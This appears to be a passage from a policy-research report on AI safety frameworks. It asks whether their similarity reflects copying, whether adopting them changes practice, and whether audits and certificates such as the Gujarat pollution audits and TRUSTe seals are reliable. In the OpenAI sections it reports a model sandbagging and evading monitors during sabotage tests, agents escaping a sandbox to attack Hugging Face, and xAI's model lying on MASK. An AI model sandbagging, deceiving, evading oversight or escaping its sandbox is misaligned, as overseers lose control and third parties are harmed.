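| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation (testing that doesn't underestimate the model) | 7 |

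The twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements. Six of them have all nine, while Cohere's has four.

This overstates the agreement somewhat because of how METR chose the elements. It drew up the list in August 2024 from what it found in common between the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were always likely to have every element. The other nine companies have 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77 per cent, which is still high. But a list based on a different company's policy would have given a different result. For example, Cohere's framework covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which most of the others leave out.

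The companies also use different names for similar things. Anthropic has "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each set one level for a model that helps people with limited skills to make a biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that helps experts to develop something new. We would expect this if companies copied a structure and relabelled it, though they could also have arrived at it independently.

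Some of the differences seem to reflect each developer's needs. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks. Magic, which develops coding models, lists cyberattacks and automated AI research as threats but biological weapons only as a potential threat.

The table also doesn't show large differences in detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies and found that a company that adopted all the others' best practices would score three times the median. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. An auditor could hardly check such a promise, so demand for certificates probably had little influence on these texts.

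Laws on frontier AI show a similar pattern. CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ more on scope, such as which models and harms they cover.

These nine documents are far from nine separate opinions. Anthropic wrote its proposal to inform the debates over state bills, and CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with AI companies. CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, earlier versions of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models. Legislators removed the requirement from both, and the final laws only ask developers to disclose whether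 they used outside evaluators. The two laws now agree on this point, but nobody had shown that outside evaluation doesn't work. (Illinois did make it compulsory.)

### Risk taxonomies

Risk taxonomies are much less alike. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the MIT group measured this. They screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 8,000 documents, read 91 in full and kept 43. They later added 31 more that experts suggested. They then listed every risk named in each document and sorted most of these risks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud or environmental harm.

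The March 2026 version listed 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. More than three quarters of the frameworks discussed failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7 per cent discussed risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

Coverage has barely changed as the collection has grown. In 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the first 43 frameworks covered an average of 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains defined at the time, which is also about eight subdomains. The 31 frameworks added later must therefore have had roughly the same average coverage. If each new author had started from the existing taxonomies and filled in the gaps, we would expect coverage to rise.

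These differences could reflect different needs, since a taxonomy for chatbots needn't cover everything that matters for military AI. But 27 of the 74 documents don't define what type of AI they are about, which is odd if their authors had particular users in mind. Slattery and colleagues also found authors using different names for the same risk, and the same name for different risks. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. We would expect authors who want credit to give old risks new names, but authors who hadn't read one another's work would do so too.

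The selection rules bias the sample towards the authorship explanation. The researchers excluded documents that only discussed existing frameworks without proposing a new one, which would remove much of the plainest copying. They also excluded taxonomies for a single sector, where we would expect the clearest differences in need. The remaining documents are mostly general taxonomies whose authors had something of their own to propose. Some of the apparent gaps may also be mistakes, because the researchers didn't have two people code each document separately. Coverage figures also don't show whether two frameworks overlap, since each could cover eight subdomains with none in common.

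### News publishers

*Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2023), a study of news organisations' guidelines for using AI, is the best-designed comparison within a single industry. The researchers contacted 207 organisations in twelve countries and obtained 52 guidelines, many of them from the web. Two people coded every document separately and rarely disagreed.

Ninety per cent of the guidelines said that the organisation should disclose its use of AI, and 85 per cent required some human supervision. Fewer mentioned data privacy (54 per cent), biased algorithms (37 per cent) or dependence on technology companies (only 10 per cent).

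Becker and colleagues also looked for shared wording. They broke each text into sequences of five words and measured how much each pair of documents differed, on a scale from 0 (the same sequences) to 1 (none in common). For comparison, they did the same with ten ordinary editorial guidelines. Most pairs of editorial guidelines scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while most pairs of AI guidelines scored above 0.6. The AI guidelines therefore had less wording in common than the editorial guidelines, which publishers had been refining for years.

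Publishers mostly agreed on principles without using the same words. Becker and colleagues still think that some publishers borrowed from others. They note that the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, which published early, sit at the centre of the main cluster of similar texts. This is weak evidence of borrowing. The texts also tended to cluster by original language, and the researchers had used software to translate 31 of the 52 documents into English, which could easily have hidden borrowed phrases.

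Journalists already shared a belief in accuracy and openness, so they might have reached the same principles about AI without copying. But earlier studies found much less agreement among publishers' social media guidelines, even though journalists wrote those too. This suggests that shared values aren't enough to explain the similarity among the AI guidelines. Timing may be part of the explanation, since 29 of the 33 AI guidelines with a known date came out in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT gave every publisher the same problem.

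Some differences matched the publishers' circumstances. Long-established newspapers were more concerned than average about data protection, perhaps because a lawsuit could threaten their business. News agencies, which had adopted AI early, allowed it at more stages of their work. But the 52 documents came from twelve countries and several types of organisation, so there were too few of each kind to test these patterns properly.

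*Guiding the Way* (De-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024) examined 37 media guidelines from 17 countries and also found that human oversight and disclosure were common principles. Its finding adds less support than it seems to, because the two studies probably analysed many of the same documents.

### Schools

The clearest evidence of copying comes from AI guidance for American schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued. These documents cover plagiarism and student data rather than catastrophes, but the study is unusual in testing both whether they were copied and whether they matched local needs.

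Much of the shared text came from TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes a model guidance document. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it. In all, Memon and colleagues found 6,239 ten-word phrases that also appeared in TeachAI's guidance. That count makes the copying look more extensive than it is, because the phrases overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them. They also found 88 sentences that were almost identical in meaning.

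States rarely took material from one another, or at least rarely admitted it. The researchers counted 61 cases of one state citing another, but the citing state openly adopted something specific in only eight. Most of the others were entries in reference lists. Citations concentrated on a few states that had published early, such as Oregon and Washington. (Memon helped to write Washington's guidance.) California was also among the first to publish, but only four other states cited it.

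Memon and colleagues tested whether the guidance reflected local needs by comparing its contents with facts about each state. The median rural share of the population was 17 per cent in states that mentioned rural schools and 28 per cent in states that didn't, though a difference this size could easily be chance. States with more pupils learning English were not significantly more likely to discuss those pupils. School spending, broadband access and party politics made no clear difference to the contents either.

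The exception was guidance on Native American communities. States that mentioned them had a median Native enrolment of 10 per cent, against 0.4 per cent elsewhere. The researchers coded Alaska's guidance as not mentioning them, although the state has a large Native population.

These results count against the idea that differences between frameworks follow users' needs, but not decisively. With only 36 documents, the tests could have missed moderate effects. The researchers also recorded only whether a document mentioned a subject, so one sentence on rural schools counted as much as a chapter.

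Some of the agreement comes from a shared legal requirement rather than copying. All but one of the documents covered data privacy, and federal law requires schools to protect pupils' data. A state would have had to cover that subject even if it had never seen another state's guidance.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose we think a safety measure has a 50 per cent chance of being useful, and that authors are three times as likely to recommend a useful measure as a useless one. If a framework recommends the measure, the odds that it is useful triple from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75 per cent chance.

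If five authors judge it independently and all recommend it, each recommendation triples the odds, taking them from even to 243 to 1, a 99.6 per cent chance. But if one author judged it and the other four copied that judgement without checking, the copies add no evidence, and the chance stays at 75 per cent.

Many real cases lie in between, because people who copy may also check what they copy. Suppose each of the four copiers keeps every useful measure but drops one in five useless ones. Each check that a measure survives multiplies its odds of being useful by 1.25. After four checks, the odds are about 7 to 1.

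| Five frameworks recommend a measure | Odds multiplied by | Chance it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| All five judged independently | 243 | 99.6% |
| One judged, four copied with some checking | 7.3 | 88% |
| One judged, four copied without checking | 3 | 75% |

Copying a measure doesn't make it worse. A state education department with few staff may do better to use a specialist's template than to write its own. But it is a mistake to count every user of the template as another expert in favour of it.

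Authors can also depend on a common source without copying one another. Many states cite TeachAI, Code.org and Digital Promise. Code.org helped to launch TeachAI, and all three wrote TeachAI's toolkit together, so they are less independent than they look. Something similar may happen with risk taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists a controls framework and a governance toolkit that build on its work. If both recommend attention to the same seven domains of risk, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two.

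The same caution applies to METR's table. All twelve companies include safeguards on deployed models, but most of them could draw on METR's work and on one another's policies. The twelve documents almost certainly contain fewer than twelve independent judgements, though nobody knows how many. The first judgement may also raise the odds less than threefold, because it was made in 2023 on the basis of arguments, with hardly any experience of using these measures.

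Omissions might be more informative than agreement, because a company that starts from a common template has to decide to leave something out. Five of the twelve companies don't commit to full capability elicitation. They may doubt that it works, or they may just want to avoid the cost.

### Telling the causes apart

Most comparisons of AI documents can't distinguish copying from independent agreement because they measure similarity of subject or meaning. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of AI policy and describes mainly two methods, in which either people identify themes or software groups documents by topic. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) uses a language model to compare two documents on 15 kinds of safety activity and score their similarity from 0 to 5. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) converts university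 AI policies into numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how close those numbers are. Two policies that both recommend testing models before release would look similar by any of these methods, whether or not their writers had read each other's work.

Searching for identical passages is a better test of copying. Political scientists do this with American state laws, as *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) explains. They collect the model bills that campaign groups write for legislators, then use software to find the same passages in a large collection of legislation. Zhu's corpus of 43 frontier safety framework texts would be well suited to such a search, but neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues ran one.

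Dates and citations help show the direction of copying. A later document can't have influenced an earlier one, but coming second doesn't prove that an author copied, especially when an event like the release of ChatGPT prompts many authors to write at once. Citations show that an author knew of a source, but an author can also copy a source without citing it.

Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of copying. If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 is 54, one may have copied the other, whereas both could easily have reached 56 on their own. If another country's AI policy cited the same non-existent papers as South Africa's withdrawn draft, it would be hard to believe that the two governments had worked independently. None of the comparisons above covered shared errors. Shared omissions are easier to find but less convincing. For example, 92 per cent of the news guidelines had no means of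 enforcement, but each publisher could have decided on its own not to bind itself.

It would also suggest copying if organisations adopted measures they had no use for. The comparison of school guidance with local populations comes closest to testing this, and it found little sign that most states had tailored their documents. Researchers could study AI companies in a similar way by checking whether they commit to tests for dangers that their models couldn't plausibly pose. With only twelve companies, though, researchers would have to study each one closely rather than rely on statistics.

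All these tests are becoming harder to interpret because organisations now use AI to help write their policies. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that organisations relying on the same few language models may produce similar wording from the start, which would add to the usual pressures to conform. It offers this only as a theory, but 11 of the 36 school guidance documents disclosed some use of AI in their preparation. Two governments that asked the same model for a draft policy could get the same sentences, and perhaps even the same invented references, without seeing each other's documents.

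## Whether adopting a framework changes what organisations do

An organisation can copy a framework word for word without changing how it works. When it says it has "adopted" the framework, it could mean any of four things. Suppose the hospital with the AI agent adopts NIST's AI RMF.

| Level of adoption | What the hospital does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the framework | Tells people it uses the AI RMF | A survey answer or public statement |
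| Writing procedures | Writes a rule that a person must approve the agent's emails to outside addresses | The document |
| Following them | Has staff read each email before approving it | Logs, interviews and spot checks |
| Reducing harm | Leaks fewer patients' records than it otherwise would have | A comparison with similar hospitals, or with wards that haven't adopted the rule |

The hospital could stop at any of these levels. For example, busy staff might approve every email without reading it, and then the rule would prevent nothing even though the log showed full compliance.

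Surveys of adoption mostly cover the first two levels, because they record what managers say their organisation has. In 2025 Pacific AI, a company that sells AI governance products, published a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a policy on using AI, but only 48 per cent said it monitored its working systems for problems such as falling accuracy or misuse. The first figure measures written procedures, and the second measures whether organisations follow them, though only by respondents' own accounts. The survey also covered how familiar people were with frameworks such as the AI RMF, which doesn't show whether they use one.

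Asking companies whether they use the AI RMF wouldn't help much, because a company that has achieved 5 of the framework's 72 outcomes and one that has achieved 70 can both truthfully say yes.

Academic research has a similar gap. Peters's *Responsible implementation of AI in government* reviewed 24 studies of how public bodies put responsible AI into practice. Eight mentioned no concrete governance mechanism. Fourteen discussed involving the people affected, but very few had evidence that this changed how the government used AI.

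### Reading a code of ethics

The cleanest test of whether a document changes decisions comes from software engineering. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code when deciding, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect from the code.

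The experimenters decided who would see the code, so the result can't be due to more ethical people choosing to read it. But the sample was small, at 168 people. If they were split evenly and each scenario had a yes-or-no answer, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The choices were also hypothetical, and no employer was checking whether participants followed the code.

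The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that publishing principles is enough to change behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about frameworks that assign specific tasks to named people, because participants only had to bear the code in mind.

### A law that employers could decide didn't apply

New York City took a stronger approach with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants.

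For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so the 95 per cent with no audit on their websites may not all have broken it. Such an employer might not use a tool the law covers, might have concluded that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which is true.

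Later evidence suggests that many of the silent employers weren't exempt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, but the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants can't easily tell that software was involved.

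### Promises to the White House

Seven frontier AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more developers joined them over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what the 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

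A zero here means that a company hadn't publicly shown what it was doing. It may have had excellent security that it preferred not to describe. The scores are better evidence about openness than about safety, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

Since then, California has made part of the weight-security promise law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. OpenAI's description includes encryption, logging and a rule that more than one person must approve access. The federal government still relies on voluntary promises. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a new self-regulatory framework from President Trump.

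### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI, which scored highest for keeping its promises to the White House, is now the subject of the most detailed dispute over whether a company follows its own framework.

OpenAI's main safety policy since December 2023 has been the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one required by the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law. Anthropic had split its policy in a similar way five months earlier. SB 53 obliges a company to follow the framework it publishes, so it matters which commitments the company puts in the legal document and which it leaves in the voluntary one.

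The legal document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct or shut down a model. It sets out three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany them, gave a risk tier in any category. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI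 at most $3 million.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document only explains how those practices align with particular regulations. By the end of September it had logged six changes to the Astra system card, and none of them added the tiers.

The wording of OpenAI's legal framework gives it some discretion. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but not expressly the tier, so it could have assigned tiers internally and left them out of the system cards. However, SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, including the results. If OpenAI did assign tiers, they would probably count as results.

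How much the omission matters depends on the category. In cybersecurity it makes little difference. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which defines that level in almost the same words the legal framework uses for Tier 3, so anyone who reads both documents can work out the missing tier.

For loss of control, however, the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent assessment. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes escaped the monitors while carrying out sabotage. A tier would have recorded whether OpenAI judged this evasion reliable. OpenAI published much of the evidence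 but not its conclusion, although it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The two sides had already had a similar dispute in February, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said that this required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. In both disputes the important facts were public, and the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

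### What the state did

California has since taken OpenAI to court over the hack that fell outside SB 53, not over the missing tiers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). On 16 November Bonta sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also accused OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to Johnson (2026, *California sues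 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The office also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and only realised it had lost control when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case won't necessarily settle whether the missing tiers violated SB 53.

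Two months before the attack, OpenAI had written in its legal framework that it ran models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to the outside world. It did have a sandbox, but the agents got out of it. OpenAI seems to have carried out its promise badly rather than ignored it. Most of the framework wouldn't have applied anyway, because its risk assessments cover released models, and internal ones only "in some cases".

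OpenAI seems to accept that this gap is a problem. It has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

### Other companies

Besides its dispute with OpenAI, the Midas Project has complaints against Google, xAI and Anthropic, which Gallagher sets out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This is an advocate's account, and some of its cases are stronger than others.

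The clearest case is xAI, because its framework set a numerical threshold. In August 2025 xAI said that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher rejects this exception because coding agents act with more autonomy than chatbots do.

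The complaint about Google is less certain. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update made a model materially more capable. In February 2026 it released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google at first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, but later told the Midas Project that it had run additional safety tests. If so, it may have kept its promise without showing that it had.

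In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But his remark illustrates a general difficulty with thresholds, because the company that would face restrictions if its model crossed one also decides whether the model has crossed it.

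### When a framework has changed a release

The best contrary evidence also comes from OpenAI. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, the company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, a level at which the Preparedness Framework requires stronger protection even during development. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use inside the company and paused any internal work that didn't meet the new rules. At launch, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

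According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that this stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had good reason to rate Astra one level lower, so the rating is better evidence that the framework works than published promises are.

The measures may also have worked, at least in tests. OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would break into surrounding systems when it couldn't solve a task. With its normal safeguards switched off, the previous model tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and has since cautioned that finding no failures in its evaluations doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

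It is hard to say how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI had just suffered a humiliating security failure and would surely have tightened its controls even without a framework. It attributes one of the delays, a two-week pause in some of its training, to the Hugging Face attack. The framework probably contributed by defining in advance what would count as Critical, which made it harder for managers to argue that Astra was an exception.

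The timing also weakens the case. In July, critics told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the attack appeared to have met the Critical criteria already. OpenAI says Astra was the first model to receive that rating and wasn't involved in the attack. If the critics are right, the framework required stronger safeguards before the attack, but OpenAI applied them only afterwards.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 avoids this problem because no scandal came first. The company released the model with stronger security and stronger protection against misuse for weapons, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Its policy required these safeguards unless the company could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and it couldn't. The policy changed the safeguards but didn't stop the release, and such documents may usually do no more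 than that.

### Why adopters may have been different all along

None of these cases reaches the last level of adoption, a reduction in harm. Comparing organisations that use a framework with organisations that don't may not show whether the framework reduces harm, because careful organisations may be more likely to adopt one. Researchers call this a selection effect. The table gives invented figures for serious incidents per 100 AI systems.

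| | Year before adoption | Year after adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Non-adopters | 12 | 10 | −2 |

Incidents fell by 2 in both groups, from 5 to 3 among adopters and from 12 to 10 among non-adopters, perhaps because everyone's models got better. On these figures, the framework prevented no incidents. Looking only at adopters would suggest that it prevented 2. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would suggest that it prevented 7, but adopters already had 7 fewer incidents before adoption.

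Selection can also make a good framework look useless. A company that has just had a scandal may adopt one to repair its reputation, and could then look worse than its rivals even if the framework helped.

The best-known real example comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to sign up to principles and codes of practice on safety and pollution, but the association had no explicit sanctions for those that ignored them.

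Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities, belonging to some 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Members reduced their pollution, as the association often pointed out, but King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

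Companies had still chosen whether to belong, so members may have had harder problems to solve. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on how well the statistical method accounts for why companies joined. But two studies using different methods failed to find the benefit the industry advertised.

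This seems to conflict with Maxwell and colleagues' finding that firms cut their toxic releases when regulation became more likely. Both findings could be true, because the threat of a law may have pushed the whole industry to pollute less while membership of Responsible Care added nothing. If AI is similar, companies may well become safer as governments pay more attention to them, and their frameworks may get undeserved credit.

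### Designs that deal with selection

Random assignment deals with selection best, because chance decides who gets the framework. McNamara and colleagues could do this with a code of ethics. Nobody can randomly assign safety policies to OpenAI and Google, but a large company could run a similar experiment internally. Suppose a bank with 40 teams that build AI agents plans to introduce a new list of security controls. It could pick 20 teams at random to start this year and let the rest start next year. After the first year, outside testers who don't know which teams have the controls would attack all 40 teams' agents with hidden instructions. If the first group's agents leaked data in 10 per cent of attacks and the second group's in 25 per cent, the controls would be the most likely explanation. Every team would eventually get the controls, so the experiment would cost the bank little more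 than the testing.

Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare how adopters and other companies change over time, as in the table of invented incidents. This "difference-in-differences" method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the framework. That is doubtful when a company adopts one just after a disaster, because an exceptionally bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever the company does. OpenAI's record after July 2026 will be difficult to interpret for this reason.

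Researchers can also use a legal cut-off. Companies just above and just below a revenue limit should be much alike, except that the law applies only to those above it. SB 53 has such a limit, but it covers far too few developers for this comparison. A law like New York City's, which could apply to thousands of employers, is more promising. Researchers could compare employers in the city with similar ones outside it, before and after enforcement began, if they could find out which employers used the software.

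None of these designs can show whether frameworks prevent the most severe harms. If frontier safety frameworks reduced catastrophes from one every fifty years to one every hundred, they would be enormously valuable, but a decade of records would probably show no catastrophes with or without them. Researchers can only measure intermediate outcomes, such as whether a safeguard withstands a simulated attack, and argue about how closely those outcomes relate to catastrophe.

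## Whether certificates, audits and scores separate good practice from bad

A hospital choosing between two AI agents can't test each supplier's framework itself, so it has to rely on somebody else's certificate, audit report or score. There is little direct evidence on whether these identify the safer AI suppliers. Economists have studied similar judgements about polluting factories, websites and well-managed firms, and found that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the checker.

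### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as an AI company does when it wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

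The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing false reports. (ISO/IEC 42006 relies on similar rules about auditors' qualifications and independence.) But many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported, because factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

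Engineers from independent colleges later measured the same pollutants at the same places to find out how false the reports were. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

Duflo and colleagues then changed the rules for about half of the 473 factories, chosen at random:

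- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to pay for the work.
- Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

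False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at factories under the new rules. So the problem was mainly the incentives, and replacing a few dishonest firms wouldn't have solved it.

Six months after the last audit, factories under the new rules also emitted less pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Yet the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Readings can fall and still exceed the limit if they start far above it. For one measure of organic waste in water, the average reading at factories whose waste water received no further treatment was 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would leave the average factory at nearly five times the limit.

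The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the state regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. A few extremely dirty factories also affect the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings are capped. The effect was clear for water pollution but too small to distinguish from chance for air pollution.

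The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency even with some rechecks. If nobody rechecked, a factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped, but this evidence is weaker because every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time.

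The same reform could be less effective for AI auditing. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a physical measurement, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Someone could similarly repeat the attacks in an AIUC-1 test on the same version of an agent. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company's governance is adequate, and a second opinion wouldn't show that the first was false. Some models can also deliberately underperform in a test, as OpenAI found when testers instructed Astra to do so.

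Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. A hospital that discovers a false AI certificate can usually do little more than change supplier.

### Privacy seals on websites

A certificate is informative only if good organisations are more likely than bad ones to hold it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether this was true of the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. A smaller scheme, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more closely.

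Edelman took data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware.

| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
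| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

About 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones. This is the reverse of what Spence's signalling theory requires, and a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and they could get the seal easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

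TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a bad site may improve and still be worse than average. A comparison of sites with and without a seal can't show whether certification made any of them safer.

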